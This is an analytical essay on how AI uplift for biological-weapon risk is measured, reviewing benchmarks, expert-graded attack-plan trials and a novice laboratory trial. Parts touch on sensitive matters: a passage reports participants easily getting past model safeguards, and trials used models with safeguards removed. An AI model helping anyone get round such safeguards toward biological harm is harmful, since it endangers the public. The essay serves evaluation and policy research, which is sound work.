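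The comparison with experts was uneven because novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had at most 30 and no AI models. The controls' scores hardly changed with extra time, but virologists know what to look for and might have used another hour well. The result therefore shows that a novice with a model can match an expert who has less time and no model. If experts also had models, their lead over novices might be larger than before.

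The control scores do help validate VCT, because a basic check on any test is whether people known to have the ability outscore people known to lack it. Virologists scored more than four times as high as novices who had the same internet access and at least three times as much time. This is a good result by the performance standard. WMDP's multiple-choice questions would be less likely to produce it because a quick search would answer many of them.

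VCT's all-or-nothing scoring stretches the differences between groups, however. Suppose that every question had six statements and that each group judged every statement independently with the same accuracy. The scores would then translate as follows. (The novices answered only 60 of the questions, so the comparison is rough.)

| Group | VCT score | Implied accuracy on each statement |
|---|---|---|
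| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 61% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 78% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 81% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | 87% |

Guessing at random would get 50% of the statements right. Scored this way, novices went from slightly better than chance without a model to about the level of a virologist with one, which is still a large change but sounds less dramatic than a fivefold increase. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections each participant would have had to change to reach the correct answer, and the assisted novices came closer on every benchmark where they could measure this. The all-or-nothing score is the better guide to uplift if one mistaken belief ruins an experiment, but it exaggerates the gap if people can change one thing and try again.

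More surprisingly, models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse (Rodriques, 2024), models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. Many participants would have raised their scores by copying the model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. For this kind of task, a model's own score therefore overstates how well a novice does with its help. The gap may shrink as people become better at using models.

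Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on its biology-related questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful for open-ended problems. But the sample had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is about five correct answers. Some participants had also found questions from this test posted in full online.

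The sample sizes are small throughout. Ten people produced all the results on the written and multiple-choice tests, and the 5.1% control score on VCT comes from a handful of correct answers. Some participants had worked in model evaluation or prompt engineering, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices. But hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers probably tried less hard than someone with a serious aim would. These limitations make the exact size of the uplift uncertain, but they are unlikely to reverse the main finding, because the gap is large and appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks.

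The study's claim about safeguards is weaker. Almost 90% of assisted participants did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. The figure comes from an automated reading of participants' written comments, which counted saying nothing about safeguards as having no difficulty. The participants were also answering exam questions, and someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have met more resistance.

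### Wrong answers, physical skill and long projects

A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer may do well on an exam, where a mistake loses one question, but badly in a laboratory. There, a confident mistake can waste weeks of work, and the novice may never find out which step was at fault. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence every half hour. When assisted novices said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls who were equally sure, so models made people slightly better judges of their own answers. But the assisted group also chose ratings near 100 much more often.

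Most of the assisted participants (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Since those who deferred more tended to score higher, much of this checking probably didn't help. That doesn't matter when the model is right, but a person whose best strategy is to trust the model has no way to catch its mistakes, and even o3 got more than half of the VCT questions wrong.

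VCT also doesn't test the first part of troubleshooting. In each question, someone who understood the procedure has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them accurately. A novice alone in a laboratory would have to do all of that before a model could help, and might photograph the wrong thing, leave out an important detail, or carry on without realising that an early step had failed. Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't measure this either, because its novices received the same finished questions as the virologists.

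Neither measurement involves handling anything. Ho and Berg note that question-and-answer tests generally miss somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by repeating a task. They suspect that sceptics exaggerate its importance, because virologists who write about these risks list it as one obstacle among several, and because some tacit knowledge can be put into words. VCT provides evidence about the tacit knowledge that can be put into words, but evaluators have to watch people work to assess the rest. A trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory found no significant gain from AI on its main measure.

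The long virology task was the closest Zhang and colleagues came to testing an extended project, and it was the only benchmark on which models didn't help. Controls scored 58.2% and assisted participants 53.4%, a difference well within chance. The team attributes this to everyone receiving the key research paper at the start, so participants only had to read it, not find it. If that is right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from locating the right information, and a novice who already had the right document would gain less. The evidence for this is thin because only about 15 people took the task and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. Thirteen hours is also short compared with the months a real project might take.

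Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made a broader version of these objections before VCT appeared. Evaluators had mostly studied access to information, an early step in the chain needed for a biological attack, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected it to the later steps. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They ask for analysis of the whole chain, comparisons with what people could already do using the internet, and test conditions that resemble the real setting. They also warn against treating their paper as a dismissal of the risk, which they say "would be irresponsible".

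One of their conclusions has not held up on the VCT questions. From the few human studies available in 2024, they judged that language models did not meaningfully add to what the internet already offered. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored more than five times as high on VCT as controls who had internet access but no models.

The request for whole-chain analysis has held up much better. High VCT scores would be strong evidence of danger only if troubleshooting were the bottleneck for most would-be attackers, and the scores can't show whether it is.

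### What a cheap test can rule out

Ho and Berg accept much of this criticism but still defend benchmarks. They looked at the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not published whether they had run any biological evaluations. When companies reported other kinds of tests, they usually gave too little detail for outsiders to interpret the results. Benchmarks were the only evaluations whose scores anyone could easily compare across companies and over time.

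The companies most often used VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. Ho and Berg consider VCT by far the most informative because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses, while they compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, the test-writers inserted errors into published procedures and asked models to find them, but a real attacker could read the correct version.

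The main defence of the test is that a low score is good evidence against real-world uplift, even though a high score is ambiguous. A model that can't answer questions about fixing a failed experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through one. The test also takes little time to run, so developers can repeat it on every new model, which they couldn't do with a laboratory trial. They can then save the expensive methods for models that score high.

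Benchmarks can filter models this way only while some models fail them. By June 2025, models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP. Justen also found that several models performed at or above expert level on WMDP's biology questions and LAB-Bench's cloning problems.

A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger while it can still rank models, as happened with VCT. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described the test as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg call this a probable mistake, since the best score was only 43.8%. They are right that the test could still tell models apart. But if evaluators use the expert baseline as their threshold for ruling out danger, they can't use VCT to clear a model that has passed it, and o3 had passed it with most of the scale still unused.

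Assisted novices outscored virologists on VCT, but this doesn't establish that they could do a virologist's job, so the expert baseline may be the wrong threshold for an alarm. Evaluators could set a higher one, but they would need laboratory evidence to justify it. Without that evidence, raising the threshold now that every leading model has passed the expert baseline would look like changing the rules to suit the result.

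Ho and Berg conclude that the existing evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but do make it hard to rule this out. They think this largely justified Anthropic's decision to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. They also think fully addressing the sceptics would require physical trials. A trial may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may understate uplift if it ends too soon, or if volunteers give up where a determined person would persist.

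### Tests built from real laboratory records

Developers have responded to saturation partly by making test material more realistic. In June 2026, OpenAI released a set of 750 tasks called *LifeSciBench*, in which Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions that need only knowledge, whereas research is often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, which has AI agents interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine laboratory tasks. Earlier tests often took their charts and images from published papers, where scientists had already selected the clearest ones, but everyday work includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

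This addresses one of VCT's gaps, because an agent that receives raw data has to find the problem itself instead of reading someone's description of it. A novice might get more help from a model that could recognise a failure in an ordinary, messy result than from one that answers hard questions about failures a virologist has already described. If so, evaluators could learn more about novice uplift from a test of basics than from a test that defeats most experts.

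Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, went further by testing decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and must choose a next step. Graders then apply 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Three other agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%.

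The agents were much better at understanding past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The agents also tended to miss the same criteria, with 182 of the 406 missed by all five.

A follow-up experiment by the same team undermines the use of these low scores as the rule-out evidence that VCT no longer provides. Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had without giving the answer. One hint, for example, told it to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. The agent then made all five decisions correctly, and its average score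 on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%. The team ran each hinted task only once, so some of the improvement may be luck. Even so, the low scores apparently came more from poor judgement about what mattered than from missing knowledge.

An experienced biologist could have written those hints, and would therefore get far more from the agent than its 40.8% score indicates. A novice probably couldn't have written them, so the same score may overstate the help a novice would get. Evaluators won't know how far the score is from the actual uplift for either user until they test people and agents together.

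Scoring is also difficult because a laboratory's recorded decision isn't necessarily the best one, and another competent biologist with the same evidence might have chosen differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Anthropic makes a similar complaint about earlier tests that grade models against individual scientists' conclusions. Anthropic's own BioMysteryBench (2026) also uses real, noisy data, but it includes only questions whose answers evaluators can verify independently, such as which organ a sample came from. This makes the answers more reliable but leaves out decisions about what to do next, which rarely have a verifiable answer.

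Researchers can also test a model's advice by trying it in the lab, which requires no answer key. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5's suggestions made a standard molecular cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. But this result covers only one procedure and doesn't show that a novice could have obtained the suggestions or carried them out.

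A test built from real records represents only the work that produced them. LabBench's tasks come from professional scientists choosing among experiments in well-equipped laboratories, often at the edge of current knowledge. In most biological threat models, the novice tries to repeat something others have already done, with worse equipment and nobody to ask. The team also reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily, so the final set is harder than a random sample of laboratory decisions. The extra difficulty suits a benchmark for tracking progress, but it makes a low score less informative about ordinary work.

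Evaluators could collect better material for this purpose from novices. When people without training attempt a harmless procedure, their notes, photographs and failed results show what problems novices have and how they describe them. A benchmark built from those records could test whether a model notices the mistake from a poor photograph and a confused question, and whether its advice would have helped that person continue.

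## Attack plans written with and without a model, graded by experts

Participants in a plan-writing trial start with only a harmful goal, such as obtaining a biological weapon. They must work out for themselves what to ask and which answers to believe, whereas a VCT question describes the failed experiment for the person answering it. Some participants have a language model, and the others have only the internet. Experts grade the plans against a rubric that lists what a sound plan must contain and which mistakes would ruin it. Researchers estimate uplift as the difference between the two groups' grades.

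Anthropic argues for this design because a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice. It says a better test has people work on something close to the feared scenario and compares them with people who have the easiest alternative, the internet. Such a test meets much of the representation standard. Companies that test people as well as models usually choose this design, but few test people at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

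### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three researchers plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, a different one for each team. Each member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

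Four experts in biology and four in security rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The study then combined the two kinds of rating into one score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect but very weak in the other. One team scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave its plan a viability score of 2.4. An ordinary average would have been 2.9.

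The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack. Their data fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published t-value, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better.

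The teams' scores differed far more than that. Plans from three teams with the same scenario and model scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. RAND had added the highest-scoring team, whose members were very experienced with language models, outside the main comparison. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of published papers, not to the model. The graders also didn't meet to discuss their reasons for this team's scores. For the other plans, that discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice the effect of having a model.

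The models in RAND's study still had their safeguards, and one of them refused many detailed questions. The study therefore tested what public products added for people who faced refusals. A trial without safeguards instead measures what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its protections.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study that gave participants less time. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet. The other half had the internet but could not use any generative AI, including the kind built into search engines, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. Participants had up to five hours to complete five separate tasks, one for each stage from the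 first idea to release, instead of writing a single plan. Each task concerned a different process and biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan.

The human graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the task. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Such corrections make real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI, like Vaccaro and colleagues, worries more about missing a real effect than about reporting a false one.

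The study can't show whether experts gain more from a model than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts' version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. A difference in gains between the groups could therefore come from expertise, safeguards or both.

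Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to future research. That still seems right. Both studies are mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are now several generations old.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (a reported 1.70-fold uplift), and 63% for people with Opus 4 (2.53-fold). Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

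Anthropic considered uplift of up to 2.8-fold acceptable and uplift of fivefold or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. That caution was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on how a few people in the control group scored. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been a 2.9-fold uplift. The upper threshold may be impossible to reach, because fivefold uplift from a 25% baseline would require a score of 125%, and Ho and Berg point out that the card does not specify whether a score could exceed 100%.

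To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs for the narrower task of writing a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The figure cited for this trial, credited to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), is a 1.97-fold gain over using the internet alone. According to a later system card, the ten people who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures each.

That later card, Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), explains the scoring in more detail. The rubric has 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates, each for a mistake that would ruin the whole procedure. Participants had 16 hours, spread over three days. Summaries of the trial give its size as 33, which includes five protocols written by AI agents working alone. The other 28 came from 12 people with Mythos Preview, 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 6 with only the internet. The comparison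 between Mythos Preview and internet-only participants therefore involves 18 people.

Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos group's protocols as significantly better than the control group's. But the best protocol from either model's users still had two critical failures, so nobody produced one that would have worked as written. Second-hand accounts give average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without a model, though one puts the control group at 0.27. The Mythos group's average is 1.7 times the control group's using the first control figure and 2.4 times using the second. The critical-failure counts are safer to rely on because Anthropic states them in the card's text.

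The agents averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who used the same model. There were only five agents, and they had more tools than the people did, but the result resembles the one on VCT, where models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Comparisons between trials are less reliable. Users of Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had one day less to complete their hours, and with groups of ten the difference may be due to chance.

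In a second trial reported in the same card, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The card mentions no control group. Graders judged from each finished plan how much the model had helped, so "uplift" here is an expert opinion rather than a measured difference compared with plans made without the model. They rated no plan as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

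Anthropic has since relied more on expert judgement. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes five teams of three that reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, though all of their plans had critical gaps. A chemistry trial did have a control group, with three people in it and seven using the model. The Claude Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026) reports mostly red-teaming and no control-group result, and explains that Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's conclusion about that model depends mostly on the weaknesses that red-teamers found. Going without a control group loses the main advantage of the original design, even if experts notice things that a trial would miss.

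### Large uplift and no workable plan

In the Mythos Preview trial, the model made people considerably better at the task, but nobody succeeded at it. A rough calculation shows how much people can improve without succeeding. If a protocol passes each of the 18 gates independently and with the same probability, the average number of failures determines how often a protocol would have none.

| Average critical failures, out of 18 | Protocols with none |
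|---|---|
| 6.6 (people with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (people with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result) | 15% |

Going from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview multiplies the chance of a flawless protocol by 27 but raises it by less than one percentage point. In the third row, about one protocol in seven has no critical failure. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are not estimates of what happened, but they show why steady progress on a rubric might produce almost no workable plans for several model generations and then many.

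Which description matters more depends largely on whether people can repair a flawed plan. Four fatal mistakes are as bad as seven for a group that follows its plan exactly as written, but a group that can find and correct its mistakes has less to fix with four. In Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't tended to carry the errors forward. A higher score therefore probably represents real help to a trained biologist and much less to a novice, even if the two wrote identical plans.

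The Opus 4 trial did fairly well under the performance standard, since it ranked the two models and the internet in the order that other tests would predict. Although it did not measure an outcome, it also comes closer than VCT to meeting the representation standard, because its participants had to plan a whole project and were compared with people who had no model.

### What the graders' scores stand for

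None of these studies carried out a plan, so every feasibility score is an expert's forecast of whether the plan would work. Mouton and colleagues expected execution to be harder than planning. Anthropic also says that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and a successful result.

Experts can also disagree widely. In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, three chemistry experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it added nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Each worked through their own scenario, so the disagreement may reflect how they used the model as well as how they graded it. An expert who tested Mythos Preview said that a model may seem most helpful on subjects the user knows least about, because the user can't see its mistakes there.

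A rubric measures only what is written down, which may not be everything the writer knows. OpenAI found that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but suspected that people who used only the internet had found some of those details without recording them. If so, part of the measured uplift could be better note-taking. On an automated virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points on the rubric, and does not believe the newer model is less able.

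The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might replace scarce experts came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with someone skilled at using language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every specialist team. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

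All six teams had the model, so the exercise tested whether the model closes the gap between specialists and generalists, and the graders' estimate had to substitute for a control group. Six teams are also too few to measure that gap. Even if specialist knowledge made no difference, two generalist teams would finish ahead of all the specialists by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists finished slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Together, the exercises suggest that the specialists' advantage had become small on this task, but they can't measure its size.

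### Unpublished rubrics and outside checking

There are strong reasons to keep these rubrics secret. An attacker could use a list of the mistakes that would ruin a weapons plan to avoid them, and a detailed marking scheme is close to an answer key. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and scoring criteria for this reason. It also limited the number of participants, partly because each new trial exposes more people to dangerous information.

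Because the rubric is secret, however, outsiders can't tell whether a plan that scores 63% is nearly workable or only thorough about the easy parts. They also can't check what changed when Deloitte revised its rubric, under which the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 provided 1.53-fold uplift. Ho and Berg conclude that readers have to take such results on trust. They add that developers have a reason to test or report too little, since evidence of danger brings extra work and delay. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 went against that incentive, but a single decision can't show that the grading is sound.

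Much of what the cards omit would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg give the range of possible scores as an example. Developers could also publish each participant's total, the number of graders per plan, whether the graders knew who had used a model, and how often they agreed. RAND published its nine-point scale, and Anthropic publishes its red-teaming scales, without revealing anything about how to carry out an attack.

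Anthropic shared its complete assessment of Opus 4, including the results it withheld from the public, with its outside testing partners. That allows some checking, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that outside evaluators' access varies between companies, which often decide what the evaluators may test. A developer could instead let independent experts regrade a random sample of plans in confidence and publish how closely their scores matched the originals. It could also run the same kind of trial on a harmless project of similar difficulty and release everything, including the plans. Such a trial could be much larger, because the participants would learn nothing dangerous. It would show outsiders whether experts can grade plans of this kind consistently, though it would not prove that the secret rubric lists the right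 mistakes.

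## The laboratory trial with 153 novices

In a laboratory trial, participants do the work themselves and their results pass or fail a test, so graders don't have to predict whether a plan would work, as they do in a plan-writing trial. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt harmless versions of the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of the time.

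Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The trial was too small to show that the models were no help, and some of its other results suggest they helped modestly.

### How the trial worked

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" means someone new to laboratory work, not necessarily to biology. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned them to the two groups, and they worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions.

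The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, cloning and producing the virus made up the core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The team chose materials that were incompatible between tasks, so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

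The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, so unlike RAND's study, the trial measured what the models could contribute with little interference from safeguards. The internet group had search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. To keep this group from using AI, the team supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools on them and on the network. Only four of the 76 later reported using AI for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

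Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together before testing. The team had publicly registered its primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before anyone started work. It later changed some details. For example, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target because it had given participants too little material to reach it. That change is unlikely to have favoured either group, because the team made it before learning who had used models.

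### What the novices achieved

On the primary outcome, the success rate was 5.2% with models and 6.6% with only the internet. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The table compares the results with the rates the team assumed when planning the trial.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
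|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners expected models to help most with cloning, where they assumed a gain of 27 percentage points, but the model group did slightly worse at it than the internet group. Participants' conversations with the models suggest this was because they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials for cloning, and the models often got these wrong. For growing cells, the models gave people usable step-by-step instructions. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

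The model group did better at two of the three core tasks but worse overall because so few people were involved. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, and four of them also completed the other two core tasks. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and five of them completed the other two. If two more of the fourteen had managed the cloning, the model group's overall rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

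The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task. The model group's success rate was 13.6 points higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. These findings support one another less than they appear to, because they all come from the same people doing the same task and the team did not correct for the number of tasks it tested. A modest benefit on this task still seems likely.

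Scientists usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, from a mentor. More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded at growing cells without one, which supports Ho and Berg's suspicion that sceptics exaggerate the obstacle of tacit knowledge. Most people in both groups failed at cloning and virus production, so even perfect help with growing cells would probably not have doubled the success rate for the whole sequence.

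### Progress through the steps

Few people finished, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22, all except the last step of cloning. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17, which matches the number of steps in the three core tasks.) The probability that AI helped, estimated with a statistical model of this progress, was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

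Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps. Some steps also record only that a person started a task or asked for materials, even if they were the wrong ones. A model that made people more willing to begin would raise those counts without making anyone more competent.

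Getting started still matters, because many novices never get past working out what to do and what they need, and someone who reaches a later step may finish if they have more time. But the internet group might also have caught up with more time, and an eight-week trial can't show which would happen.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power to detect that gap. But far fewer people succeeded than expected, so the trial lost much of its power.

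Using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with models. So if the models had nearly doubled the novices' chance of success, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times out of three. Detecting it with 90% power would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

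The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the model group. The planners had assumed a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside that range. In relative terms, they had assumed that models would multiply success by 2.15 (40.4 divided by 18.8), which is inside the interval for the risk ratio, whose upper limit is 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn failure into success for one novice in five, but it leaves open whether they doubled a small chance of success.

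Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues gave fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect relevant to safety, and the trial rules out an effect that large for this task. But a gain of 7 percentage points is 70 extra successes in every thousand attempts, and few people would call that negligible if it carried over to a real weapons project.

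The team's response to the low power was to pool the results of all five tasks. This analysis was post hoc, meaning that the team chose it after seeing the results. In simplified form, the model for person i attempting task t is:

log-odds of success = aₜ + sᵢ + bₜ × Mᵢ

Here aₜ is how easy the task is, sᵢ is the person's skill, and Mᵢ is 1 for someone with AI models and 0 for someone without. The effect of having models, bₜ, can differ between tasks, but the analysis assumes these effects come from a common distribution, so tasks with many successes can inform the estimates for tasks with few.

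For the core sequence, the pooled analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (Given the statistical model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval.) For a "typical" task of this kind that the participants had not attempted, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that models help at all is 85.5%. The figure of 1.42 is a prediction about a single task, not an estimate of how much more often people would complete a virus.

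These estimates are the best summary of the trial, but they rely on only five tasks. Nearly four-fifths of the internet group passed the warm-up, so models could not have multiplied success there by more than about 1.3. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task, and the analysis counts those who never got that far as failing both. Because the tasks were few and not independent, an estimate for a typical task should carry less weight than its interval suggests.

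### Why strong models gave weak help

A few months before the trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why it gave novices so little measurable help. Experts wrote VCT's questions, whereas these novices had to write their own. The novices may also not have used the models well, in which case more skilled users would have gained more.

Zhang and colleagues' study helps to separate these explanations. Its novices did much better on VCT with help from nearly the same models, so ordinary people can get useful answers when the question is already written. The gap is therefore probably due less to a general lack of skill with chatbots than to the extra work of describing the problem and carrying out the solution by hand.

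Some evidence suggests that participants used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify a failed experiment. (The true share may be lower, because the count covered only OpenAI's and Google's models. Claude's records did not include the files.) However, neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. This result is hard to interpret, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking.

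Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense, since manual work is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that they did.

### How closely the trial resembles the danger

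The trial comes much closer to the representation standard than any test discussed so far. Its participants handled real materials, had to meet an objective measure of success, and were compared with people who had a realistic alternative. But the trial differs from the threat model in several ways, and these differences do not all bias the result in the same direction.

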